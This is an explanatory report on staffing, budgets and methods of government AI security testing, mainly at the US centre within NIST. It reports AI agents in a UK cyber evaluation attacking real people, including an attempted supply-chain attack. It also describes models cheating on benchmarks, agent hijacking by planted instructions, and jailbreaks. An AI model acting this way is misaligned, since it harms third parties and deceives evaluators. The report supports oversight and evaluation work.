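# Staff, budgets and reorganisation in government AI security testing

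## Which public bodies test AI systems, and what capacity means

Government AI security testing is public bodies' work to find out whether advanced AI models could help someone mount a cyberattack, make a biological or chemical weapon, or cause harm on a similar scale. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few private companies build. The work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or both. Pre-deployment testing means evaluation before the developer releases the model. Britain and the United States set up dedicated teams in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024.

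### Why governments test models themselves

Companies test their own models and know far more about them than any official does. They have the training data, the internal test results and versions of the model without safeguards. They also have a product to sell. An official who has only the company's report cannot easily tell a thorough test from a weak one, since the company may report finding nothing alarming in either case. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, Garance Burke contrasts AI companies, which have largely policed themselves, with the US road safety agency, which crashes vehicles itself, publishes the data and sets national standards.

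Secrecy is the other main reason. To judge whether a model's instructions for a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know what works, and governments keep much of that knowledge classified. A realistic test of cyber operations may likewise draw on intrusion methods that an intelligence agency will not share with a company. The US testing centre therefore chairs a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security. In March 2026, according to NIST (2026), its other members were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War (formerly Defense), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it brings expertise that a standards agency would otherwise lack.

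Foreign models are another reason for the US government to do its own testing, since Chinese developers don't have to report to it. NIST lists 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the testers didn't need permission.

### The bodies and their powers

The main American tester is a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. The named priorities are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and helps industry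 write voluntary standards. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or withhold one from release.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. It works on measurement science and technical standards, and has no power to license AI developers. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs its own AI evaluation research, separate from the centre's.

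The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. It can issue binding directives to federal agencies but not to AI companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects national security systems, the government networks that carry classified or military information.

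The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave both agencies a part in model testing on 2 June 2026. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They may decline, and the order expressly states that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished.

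Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a team inside the government's science and technology department, says its mission is to give governments "an empirical understanding of advanced AI". It too works by voluntary agreement and has no power to stop a release. It reports "priority access to top models", and in late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

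The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. No other body described here can compel a developer to submit a model for testing.

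In the United States, testing depends heavily on the terms of voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST describes three benefits for the testers: privileged access to models before and after release, the ability to share results with the developer in confidence, and a waiver of the terms of service, which ordinarily forbid customers to "jailbreak" a model (get round its safeguards). Without the waiver, CAISI could hardly do red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would.

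Under the May agreements, developers may also supply versions of their models with reduced or absent safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions matter because a refusal reveals little about a model's ability. The model may have the dangerous knowledge and provide it once somebody finds the right wording. Finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it goes much faster when safeguards are reduced or removed.

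### The US centre's names and its place in government

The centre has had three names in three years.

| Date | Name | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | The Biden administration announces a new institute at NIST to evaluate the most advanced models |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames it and gives it a new list of tasks |
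| Autumn 2026 | CAISSI | A new name, with nearly the same tasks, follows a presidential order of 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" |

Accounts differ on where the centre sits. AP calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", though the same story says its acting director also heads its "parent institute". Official documents clearly place it within NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) promised that the centre would "continue to operate within NIST", and NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements also placed it there. The latest renaming does not seem to have moved it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, dated 24 November 2026, asked for comments on a draft from "NIST CAISSI" and numbered the draft in a NIST publication series. ("SI" is the administration's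 abbreviation for super intelligence.) An organisation page that NIST last updated in September 2025 omits the centre, but it covers only the top layer of offices and programmes.

The centre is part of NIST, whatever informal reporting lines it may have. A budget cut, hiring freeze or shutdown at NIST can therefore affect the testers even when it isn't aimed at them.

### Capacity and standing

In this report, capacity means what a team can deliver with its money, staff, skills, computing power and access to models. A surplus of one of these rarely makes up for a shortage of another. A team with a large budget but no biologist cannot judge whether a model's laboratory advice is sound. If the team has a biologist but no early access to the model, it can assess the advice well, but only after the public has started using the model. Governments publish headcount and budget figures most readily,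 but either can mislead on its own.

Standing is a team's legal basis, its place in government and the weight its findings carry with decision-makers. It can change while capacity stays the same. The order of June 2026 gave the lead on cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. It listed the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, among the officials to consult, and did not mention the centre. The order left the centre's testers and computers in place but changed whose judgement would decide which models are dangerous.

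A testing body can have plenty of capacity but little standing. For example, a team of two hundred skilled testers with early access to every important model might discover that one model gives working help with attacks on power stations, and tell the developer and the responsible minister. If the developer had no duty to act and the minister had no law under which to delay the release, any repair would depend on the company's goodwill. The team's work may still do good, since companies have their own reasons to repair flaws they know about, and NIST names better safeguards as a purpose of sharing results in confidence. UK AISI, the nearest real example, cannot block anything, although AP puts its annual budget at about eight times that of the US centre.

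An office with strong legal powers but only five testers could demand a company's model, documents and an explanation, and could threaten a fine. To impose the fine, however, it would have to show that the company broke a rule, and five people with a queue of models would spend most of their time reading what the companies have written about themselves. The office would then be relying on the companies' own accounts, which government testing was supposed to prevent. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, though somebody in the office still has to choose the experts, brief them and understand their findings.

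Capacity and standing are linked through access to models. A testing team can buy computing time and, with some difficulty, hire people, but in the United States and Britain only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. Developers have more reason to do so for a team with influence in government, so a team that loses standing can later lose capacity.

A public body with high standing can still reach a wrong finding. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. She bases her objection on the design of the process rather than on a known mistake, which an outsider would have trouble finding because the process is classified.

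### How money reaches a US testing team

News reports often confuse three kinds of American budget figure. The president first sends Congress a *request*, which is a non-binding proposal. Congress may separately pass an *authorisation*, a law that sets up or continues a programme and often names a sum that later laws may provide. Only an *appropriation* gives an agency money to spend. Congress can appropriate less than it authorised, and more or less than the president requested. A "proposed cut" in a headline may therefore never happen, and Congress may authorise $50 million for testing without ever appropriating any of it.

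All of this follows the fiscal year, which begins on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. Funding can come months after an announcement, as it did when the centre began. The administration announced the institute a month into fiscal 2024, but the appropriation that funded its start became law only in March 2024, more than five months into the year. Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* records that the appropriation included $10 million for this purpose.

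When Congress has passed no appropriation by 1 October, it usually adopts a stopgap law that continues funding at roughly the old rate. If it doesn't, most of NIST's work stops. During the funding lapse in autumn 2025, NIST posted a notice that it was not updating most of its website and would not answer submitted forms. Programmes with other funding continued, as did a few that the government had exempted, including the national database of software vulnerabilities.

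A president can assign work to an agency by executive order but cannot appropriate money that way. The June 2026 order contains the standard clause making everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order therefore gave the NSA and CISA new testing duties but no new money.

Federal budgets count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which measure paid working time. One FTE is one person working full time for a year, about 2,080 hours, or two people working half time. Someone who leaves halfway through the year counts as half. An agency that loses a tenth of its people in September, the last month of the fiscal year, will therefore report almost the same FTE total for that year as if they had all stayed. The full loss appears only in the next year's total. FTE totals also exclude contractors.

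## What one evaluation demands in people, time and computing

An evaluation begins when the testers get access to the model and ends when they tell the developer and the government what it can do. In between, they choose which risks to look for, build or update their tests, work out how to get the model's best performance, run the tests, read the records and try to break the safeguards. These stages need quite different people. A mistake at an early stage can spoil the later ones, for instance when a team spends a month testing a copy of a model it has set up wrongly.

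### Access and the choice of risks

American developers keep most of their strongest models on their own servers, so testers work with whatever version the developer gives them. A lawyer and an engineer who knows what to ask for have to negotiate which version that is, how long the testers have it and how much they may learn about its safeguards. UK AISI said its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. A team given access only a few days before launch would have to skip that study and try well-known attacks.

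Testers don't have to negotiate access to open-weight models, but they have to run the models themselves. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ran the model on the centre's cloud servers. They repeated two of the developer's published tests to see whether they got the same scores. Without that check, testers can mistake a fault on their servers for a weakness in the model. CAISI also warned that tests through the developer's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

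The US centre's remit names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but leaves open what to test in each. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) separates CAISI's automated tests of general ability, in areas such as software engineering and mathematics, from its national security tests, which it coordinates with other agencies. The national security tests need people who know what stops attackers today, because help with an easy step adds little danger. Without such people, a team tends to measure whatever is easiest to score. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results show that GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than American models did, but not whether it would help anyone make a pathogen.

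### Building the tests and bringing out ability

Most automated tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To build a cyber benchmark, security engineers have to collect the tasks, check that each has a solution and set up computers for the model to attack. CAISI drew one such benchmark from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform at Arizona State University. Biology and chemistry benchmarks need scientists to write the questions and scoring guides.

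Benchmarks also become less useful once their answers are public, because developers may train on them, by accident or otherwise, and the test then measures memory. CAISI keeps its software benchmark PortBench unpublished for this reason. This approach proved useful in July 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored well below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A team without the time to write new tests would have had little evidence for checking that claim. Updating a test can, however, make its scores impossible to compare with earlier ones. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions about Chinese political narratives when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, and had to warn readers not to compare the scores with its earlier DeepSeek results.

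Elicitation is engineering work, much of it trial and error. Engineers try different prompts and build scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Small choices can affect the scores. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

The computing allowance also affects the results. CAISI stopped each attempt at its cyber and PortBench tasks after a million "weighted tokens". A token is a word or part of a word, and the weighting counts what a model writes more heavily than what it reads. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising such caps changes how capable a model appears and how fast the strongest models seem to be improving, so a test that fails to draw out a model's full abilities gives false reassurance.

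### Running the tests and reading the transcripts

Running the tests takes computers and engineers to keep them working. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) estimated that CAISI needs only 8 per cent as much money for computing as for staff and overheads. Runs sometimes go wrong. In CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, technical problems with one American model's run forced CAISI to drop a benchmark from the cost comparison. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks, and its July report still included that estimate.

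Cyber tests also need security engineers to keep the model inside the test environment. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install. If containment is rushed, a test can therefore cause the kind of incident it was meant to help prevent.

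Each attempt leaves a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and did. Scores alone can mislead. A model may pass by finding the answer online or by tricking the scoring program. It may fail because it refused, a tool broke or the question was faulty. CAISI found both kinds of false pass in its own records, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The person reading the transcript has to know the subject well enough to tell an ingenious solution from a cheat.

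Evaluations can produce far more text than staff can read. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages. If half of them ran to 24 pages and a reader needed two minutes a page, reading that half would take about 2,560 hours, or more than a year for one full-time employee. Teams can read a sample instead, but CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

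### Attacking the safeguards and reporting the results

Red-teaming needs people who can invent attacks as well as repeat known ones. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws it found were "useless" because other protections blocked them, according to CyberScoop. CAISI's researchers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. OpenAI said the team combined expertise in cybersecurity and in AI agents. A team with only one of those skills, or with a week less, might have accepted the engineers' first answer. Such work can also take months. UK AISI's safeguard testing with OpenAI ran from May to August 2025.

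The developer needs a report it can act on, preferably before release, with steps to reproduce each flaw. Officials need a plain account of what the model can do and how sure the testers are. If the testers rush the report, officials may get a score without an explanation of its limits. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the public could download it from then on. CAISI dated its 21-page report 8 July, 22 days after the release, but the report quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so editing evidently continued until at least that date.

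Findings may also fail to reach the developers who could fix the problems they describe. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), prompted by reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing, notes that the June 2026 executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share its classified assessments with developers.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI's two evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek show what these stages produce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. One American model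 cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

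CAISI ran the hijacking tests in a simulated environment, and NIST's announcement gives the result as a ratio without the underlying rates.

The next evaluation covered ability and cost but not safeguards. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields and published the results on 1 May. Results on five of the nine benchmarks show where the gap lay.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
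|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

In its own report, DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly level with models about two months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both can be honest readings of the tests each side ran, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

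CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine the benchmarks. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this estimate, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

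The "eight months" figure depends on giving the five fields equal weight. On cyber tasks alone, UK AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models. On five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. The evaluation did not test whether V4 would help with a biological or chemical weapon.

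### What "more than 40 evaluations" counts

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* stated on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on models that were still unreleased. The preceding sentence in that document describes what the agreements with developers make possible: testing before release, assessment after release and other research. The figure therefore combines all of these, although people sometimes repeat it as a count of published reports.

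Most of the 40 evaluations cannot have been public. CAISI's main published evaluations up to that date were the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, written with UK AISI, and the reports on DeepSeek's earlier models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The three reports on Chinese models may not belong in the count, since testing an open-weight model requires no agreement. NIST also did not define an evaluation, so a two-day rerun of old benchmarks and a two-month red-teaming project might each count as one. The number is therefore a poor measure of workload.

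### A worked example

This example uses assumed figures to show how the calculation works. It gives the person-weeks needed to evaluate one model thoroughly, first largely by hand and then with a ready test suite and good AI tools.

| Stage | Largely by hand | Ready suite and AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 3 | 2 |
| Choosing the risks | 2 | 1 |
| Building or updating tests | 8 | 2 |
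| Elicitation | 6 | 4 |
| Running the tests | 3 | 1 |
| Reading transcripts | 6 | 2 |
| Red-teaming the safeguards | 8 | 6 |
| Reporting | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **40** | **21** |

We also assume that each employee works 44 weeks a year and that the team spends half its time testing particular models and the rest on management, research, standards and new test suites. A team of 25 then has 550 person-weeks a year for testing, enough for about 14 evaluations by hand. A team of 100 could do 55. IFP estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year, including salary and other employment costs, so the staff for one evaluation by hand would cost about $320,000. Computing would add about $28,000 at IFP's ratio, or considerably more if the testers raised the caps.

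The real numbers are at least of the same order of magnitude. MLex (2025) reported in December that UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models in roughly two years, or about 15 a year. UK AISI already had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024, and it also does a good deal of other research.

The team of 25 could not have kept up with model releases in autumn 2026. Google alone released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If all other developers together made eight more major releases between September and November, the total would be twelve. In those three months, the team of 25 could evaluate three models by hand, and the team of 100 could evaluate all twelve.

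A team needs nine or ten people working on nothing else to complete a 40-person-week evaluation in the 30 days of early access envisaged in the June order. If Google's four models had come at even intervals, each with its own 30 days, about two of these periods would have overlapped at any time, requiring about 19 testers. The team of 25 has only 12 or 13 available on average. It would have to choose which models to test or test each one less thoroughly, although a minor update to a model it already knew would need less work.

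### What automation saves

Under the same assumptions, a ready suite and AI tools would let the team of 25 run about 26 evaluations a year and the team of 100 about 105. CAISI's reports suggest that reuse saves a lot of labour. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in its July report on GLM-5.2 had also appeared in the DeepSeek V4 report. The GPT-5.5 scores in the two reports match after rounding, so CAISI seems to have carried them over instead of rerunning the tests.

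It is less clear how long a test suite lasts. IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, but the mathematics scores are already evidence against this. Every model in the July table scored at least 95 per cent on all three mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks can barely distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. PortBench still separated them, with GLM-5.2 scoring 42 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 80 per cent. Teams can reuse hard, unpublished tests for longer, but these take the most expert work to write. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory began in July 2026. To keep test data fresh, the programme withholds it from models until the test. It starts with models that handle images and text.

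AI tools probably save the most time in reviewing transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that there were too many models and benchmarks to read every transcript by hand. The centre gave language models a scoring guide that listed known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, and had them mark suspicious transcripts. Staff then confirmed every case the centre reported. UK AISI has released its own tools for following an agent's work and for stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

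Some red-teaming is now automated too. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, so a team that used only those might have called the model secure. CAISI also ran an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. The search covered only one attack task and one route into the agent, and CAISI's staff had to choose the task and the route as well as build the system.

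Written guidance is also limited. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI's call for comments on draft guidance, said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from the international network of government testing bodies, does not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret its results or red-team safeguards.

Some of the work still needs specialists. An AI reviewer can report that a model gave a detailed answer about a pathogen, but a virologist has to judge whether the method would work, and may need a security clearance to do so. People also have to check the AI reviewers, because models that cheat on tests may not judge cheating reliably. Some risks have no settled test to automate. For example, the US centre's remit includes looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular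 input, but IFP calls building tests for them an open research problem.

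## What the US centre receives and what its tasks would cost

Congress gave the US centre $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. At the rates IFP uses to cost the centre's work, that pays for about 22 people, slightly fewer than the team of 25 in the worked example. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but by early December 2026 Congress had not provided it.

### The money so far

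The appropriation has stayed level since the centre began, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (July 2026). The other known source of funding is a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs to help agencies improve their computer systems. According to IFP, the centre got the loan before it was renamed in June 2025. The money was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and working out how federal agencies could adopt AI securely.

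The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. IFP and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* both count half of it in each year, which brings the centre's funding for fiscal 2026 to about $15 million. The actual split may have been less even. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from the GSA for IT modernisation in 2025, which could be the first instalment, though NIST doesn't name the fund.

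| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | about $5 million | about $15 million |
| 2026 | $10 million | about $5 million | about $15 million |
| 2027, under the stopgap law | annual rate of about $10 million | none scheduled | about $10 million |
| 2027, as the administration requested | $27 million | none | $27 million |

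The loan period ended on 30 September 2026. Unless the centre had some of the money left, it began fiscal 2027 with about a third less than the year before.

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to AI research across NIST, in a statement attached to the appropriations law and quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Some accounts wrongly attribute the whole sum to the centre. IFP puts the centre's share at "up to" $10 million, and a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) divides the money the same way. The other $45 million was for AI research and measurement elsewhere in NIST.

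NIST's budget tables list $56 million for AI in 2026, including $11 million for the centre's existing base, which again leaves $45 million for everything else. NIST doesn't explain the additional million.

### The request for 2027

The administration wants to add $16 million to that base of $11 million, which would bring the total to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by NIST's budget and policy directors, gave the new total as $28 million, apparently by counting the whole $17 million rise in NIST's AI budget as the centre's. But about $0.95 million of that rise is an adjustment to the existing AI budget, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

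About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The remaining $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations.

The increase includes 34 permanent posts. Five are for AI research scientists, five for evaluation scientists, four for research engineers and two for senior specialists in cyber offence. Most of the others are for computing, data and support staff. NIST names chemical and biological threats among the reasons for the increase, but no post is titled biologist or chemist. One of the two "physical scientists" might be a chemist. The centre would probably have to rely on existing staff, contractors or other agencies for biology.

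Salaries are $143,913 or $169,279 for the technical posts and $77,771 for administrative support. NIST expects some posts to be vacant for part of the first year, so it counts only 25 full-time equivalents in 2027. Pay and benefits account for $5.1 million of the $16 million that year. Contracts, outside services and grants account for $6.5 million, and equipment, communications, maintenance and supplies make up about $4.4 million.

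With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, NIST expects to publish four in 2027, rising to five a year by 2029. The additional money would then buy seven more reports a year, at about $2.3 million each. The centre publishes only some of its work, so the cost per evaluation is much lower.

### What Congress has done with the request

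The House Appropriations Committee's bill *H.R. 8845* (2026), which would fund the Commerce Department in fiscal 2027, came out of committee on 15 May. According to Gates and Szakal, it would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. They list the House amounts by account and give no separate figure for the centre.

The Senate was further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its 12 November draft for markup, the meeting where a committee amends and votes on a bill.

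In the meantime the government has run on a stopgap law, signed on 2 September. It keeps agency funding at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. The law also extends the Technology Modernization Fund to that date but doesn't give the centre another loan.

By the end of November, another stopgap funding bill looked likely. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber had finished the annual spending bills. House appropriators published their version of the stopgap on 8 December, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*. It would extend funding to 19 March 2027 and add full-year bills only for military construction, veterans' affairs and the legislative branch. Senate leaders wanted a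 larger package, but it would also fund agencies only into early 2027.

Under the House plan, the centre would be funded at the old rate for 170 days, or 47 per cent, of the fiscal year. Even if the full increase arrived the next day and all 34 recruits started work at once, the centre would gain only about 18 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2027, not 25.

NIST could find some money without waiting for Congress. IFP says that roughly 70 per cent of NIST's laboratory account is flexible, and that the Commerce Department's fund for one-off expenses is typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could also pay the centre for evaluations.

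IFP puts the laboratory account at about $1.1 billion, but NIST can reallocate less than that. In fiscal 2026, $405 million of the account was for projects that members of Congress had chosen, leaving $844 million for NIST's own work. If 70 per cent of that is flexible, NIST could reallocate about $590 million. Giving the centre $16 million would take less than 3 per cent of that amount, and the money would have to come from the other laboratories.

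### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP published its estimate in May 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had proved markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models. It listed the jobs the administration had given the centre, mainly in the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, and sorted them into four workstreams. It estimated the staff each workstream would need after talking to people at evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in similar bodies. IFP then estimated that a "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one, able to do every job on the list, $84 million.

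The staff numbers in this table are IFP's cost for each workstream divided by $351,000, IFP's cost for one employee before general overheads, contracting and computing.

| Workstream | Cost in the $84 million version | Staff | With $26 million | With $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 | No capacity for AI hackathons or joint work with the defence research agency DARPA | A small team for both |
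| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | Basic evaluations and baseline standards | All the evaluations and standards on the list |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | Core tests of new American and foreign models, and basic research on foreign use of AI | More tests, more often, and joint work with intelligence agencies |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and standards bodies | $10.2 million | 29 | Twice-yearly meetings and a small international team | Larger teams for standards, incident response and protecting AI companies' secrets |

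The four workstreams add up to $52 million and 148 people. The rest of the $84 million covers leadership and support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

By this account, the administration's request would fund roughly the limited version of the centre. That version would still test new models for the main dangers, including help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But its staff would have little time left to advise intelligence agencies on what to find out about foreign AI, or to help set up a proposed centre where infrastructure operators could report AI-enabled attacks.

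### What one person costs

IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, a ratio based on NIST's own accounts. It then adds 10 per cent for other overheads. On the resulting sum it adds 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. For one person the calculation is:

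- $195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360 for salary, benefits and running costs
- $351,360 × 1.10 = $386,496 with other overheads
- $386,496 × 1.18 = about $456,000 with contracts, grants and computing

At $456,000 per person, $10 million pays for about 22 people, $27 million for 59 and $84 million for 184. These headcounts are also calculated from IFP's rates.

The official request is close to this. It is for $16.05 million and 34 new posts, or about $472,000 a post, which is 3.5 per cent more than IFP's rates imply. At IFP's rates, the existing $11 million would pay for about 24 people. The new posts would bring the total to about 58, one fewer than the 59 above.

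The two estimates agree partly by luck, because NIST plans to pay people less than IFP assumed and spend more on contracts and equipment, and these differences nearly cancel out. NIST's average salary for the new posts is about $145,500, a quarter below IFP's figure. If every post were filled for the whole year, salaries would make up 31 per cent of the increase, compared with 43 per cent in IFP's calculation.

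IFP's $84 million total is hard to reconcile with its stated staffing ratio. The total implies about 36 leadership and support staff, or one for every four people in the workstreams, but IFP says it used a ratio of six to ten technical staff per support worker. Even at six to one, its rates give a total of about $79 million. The difference is too small to affect the main conclusion, but it means the $84 million figure is only approximate.

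### How much depends on the assumptions

IFP uses the same salary for all staff. It acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers, some of whom would need more than the ordinary pay scale allows. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whom the centre hires. Each $10,000 added to the average salary raises the cost per head by about $23,000, because all the other items are percentages of pay.

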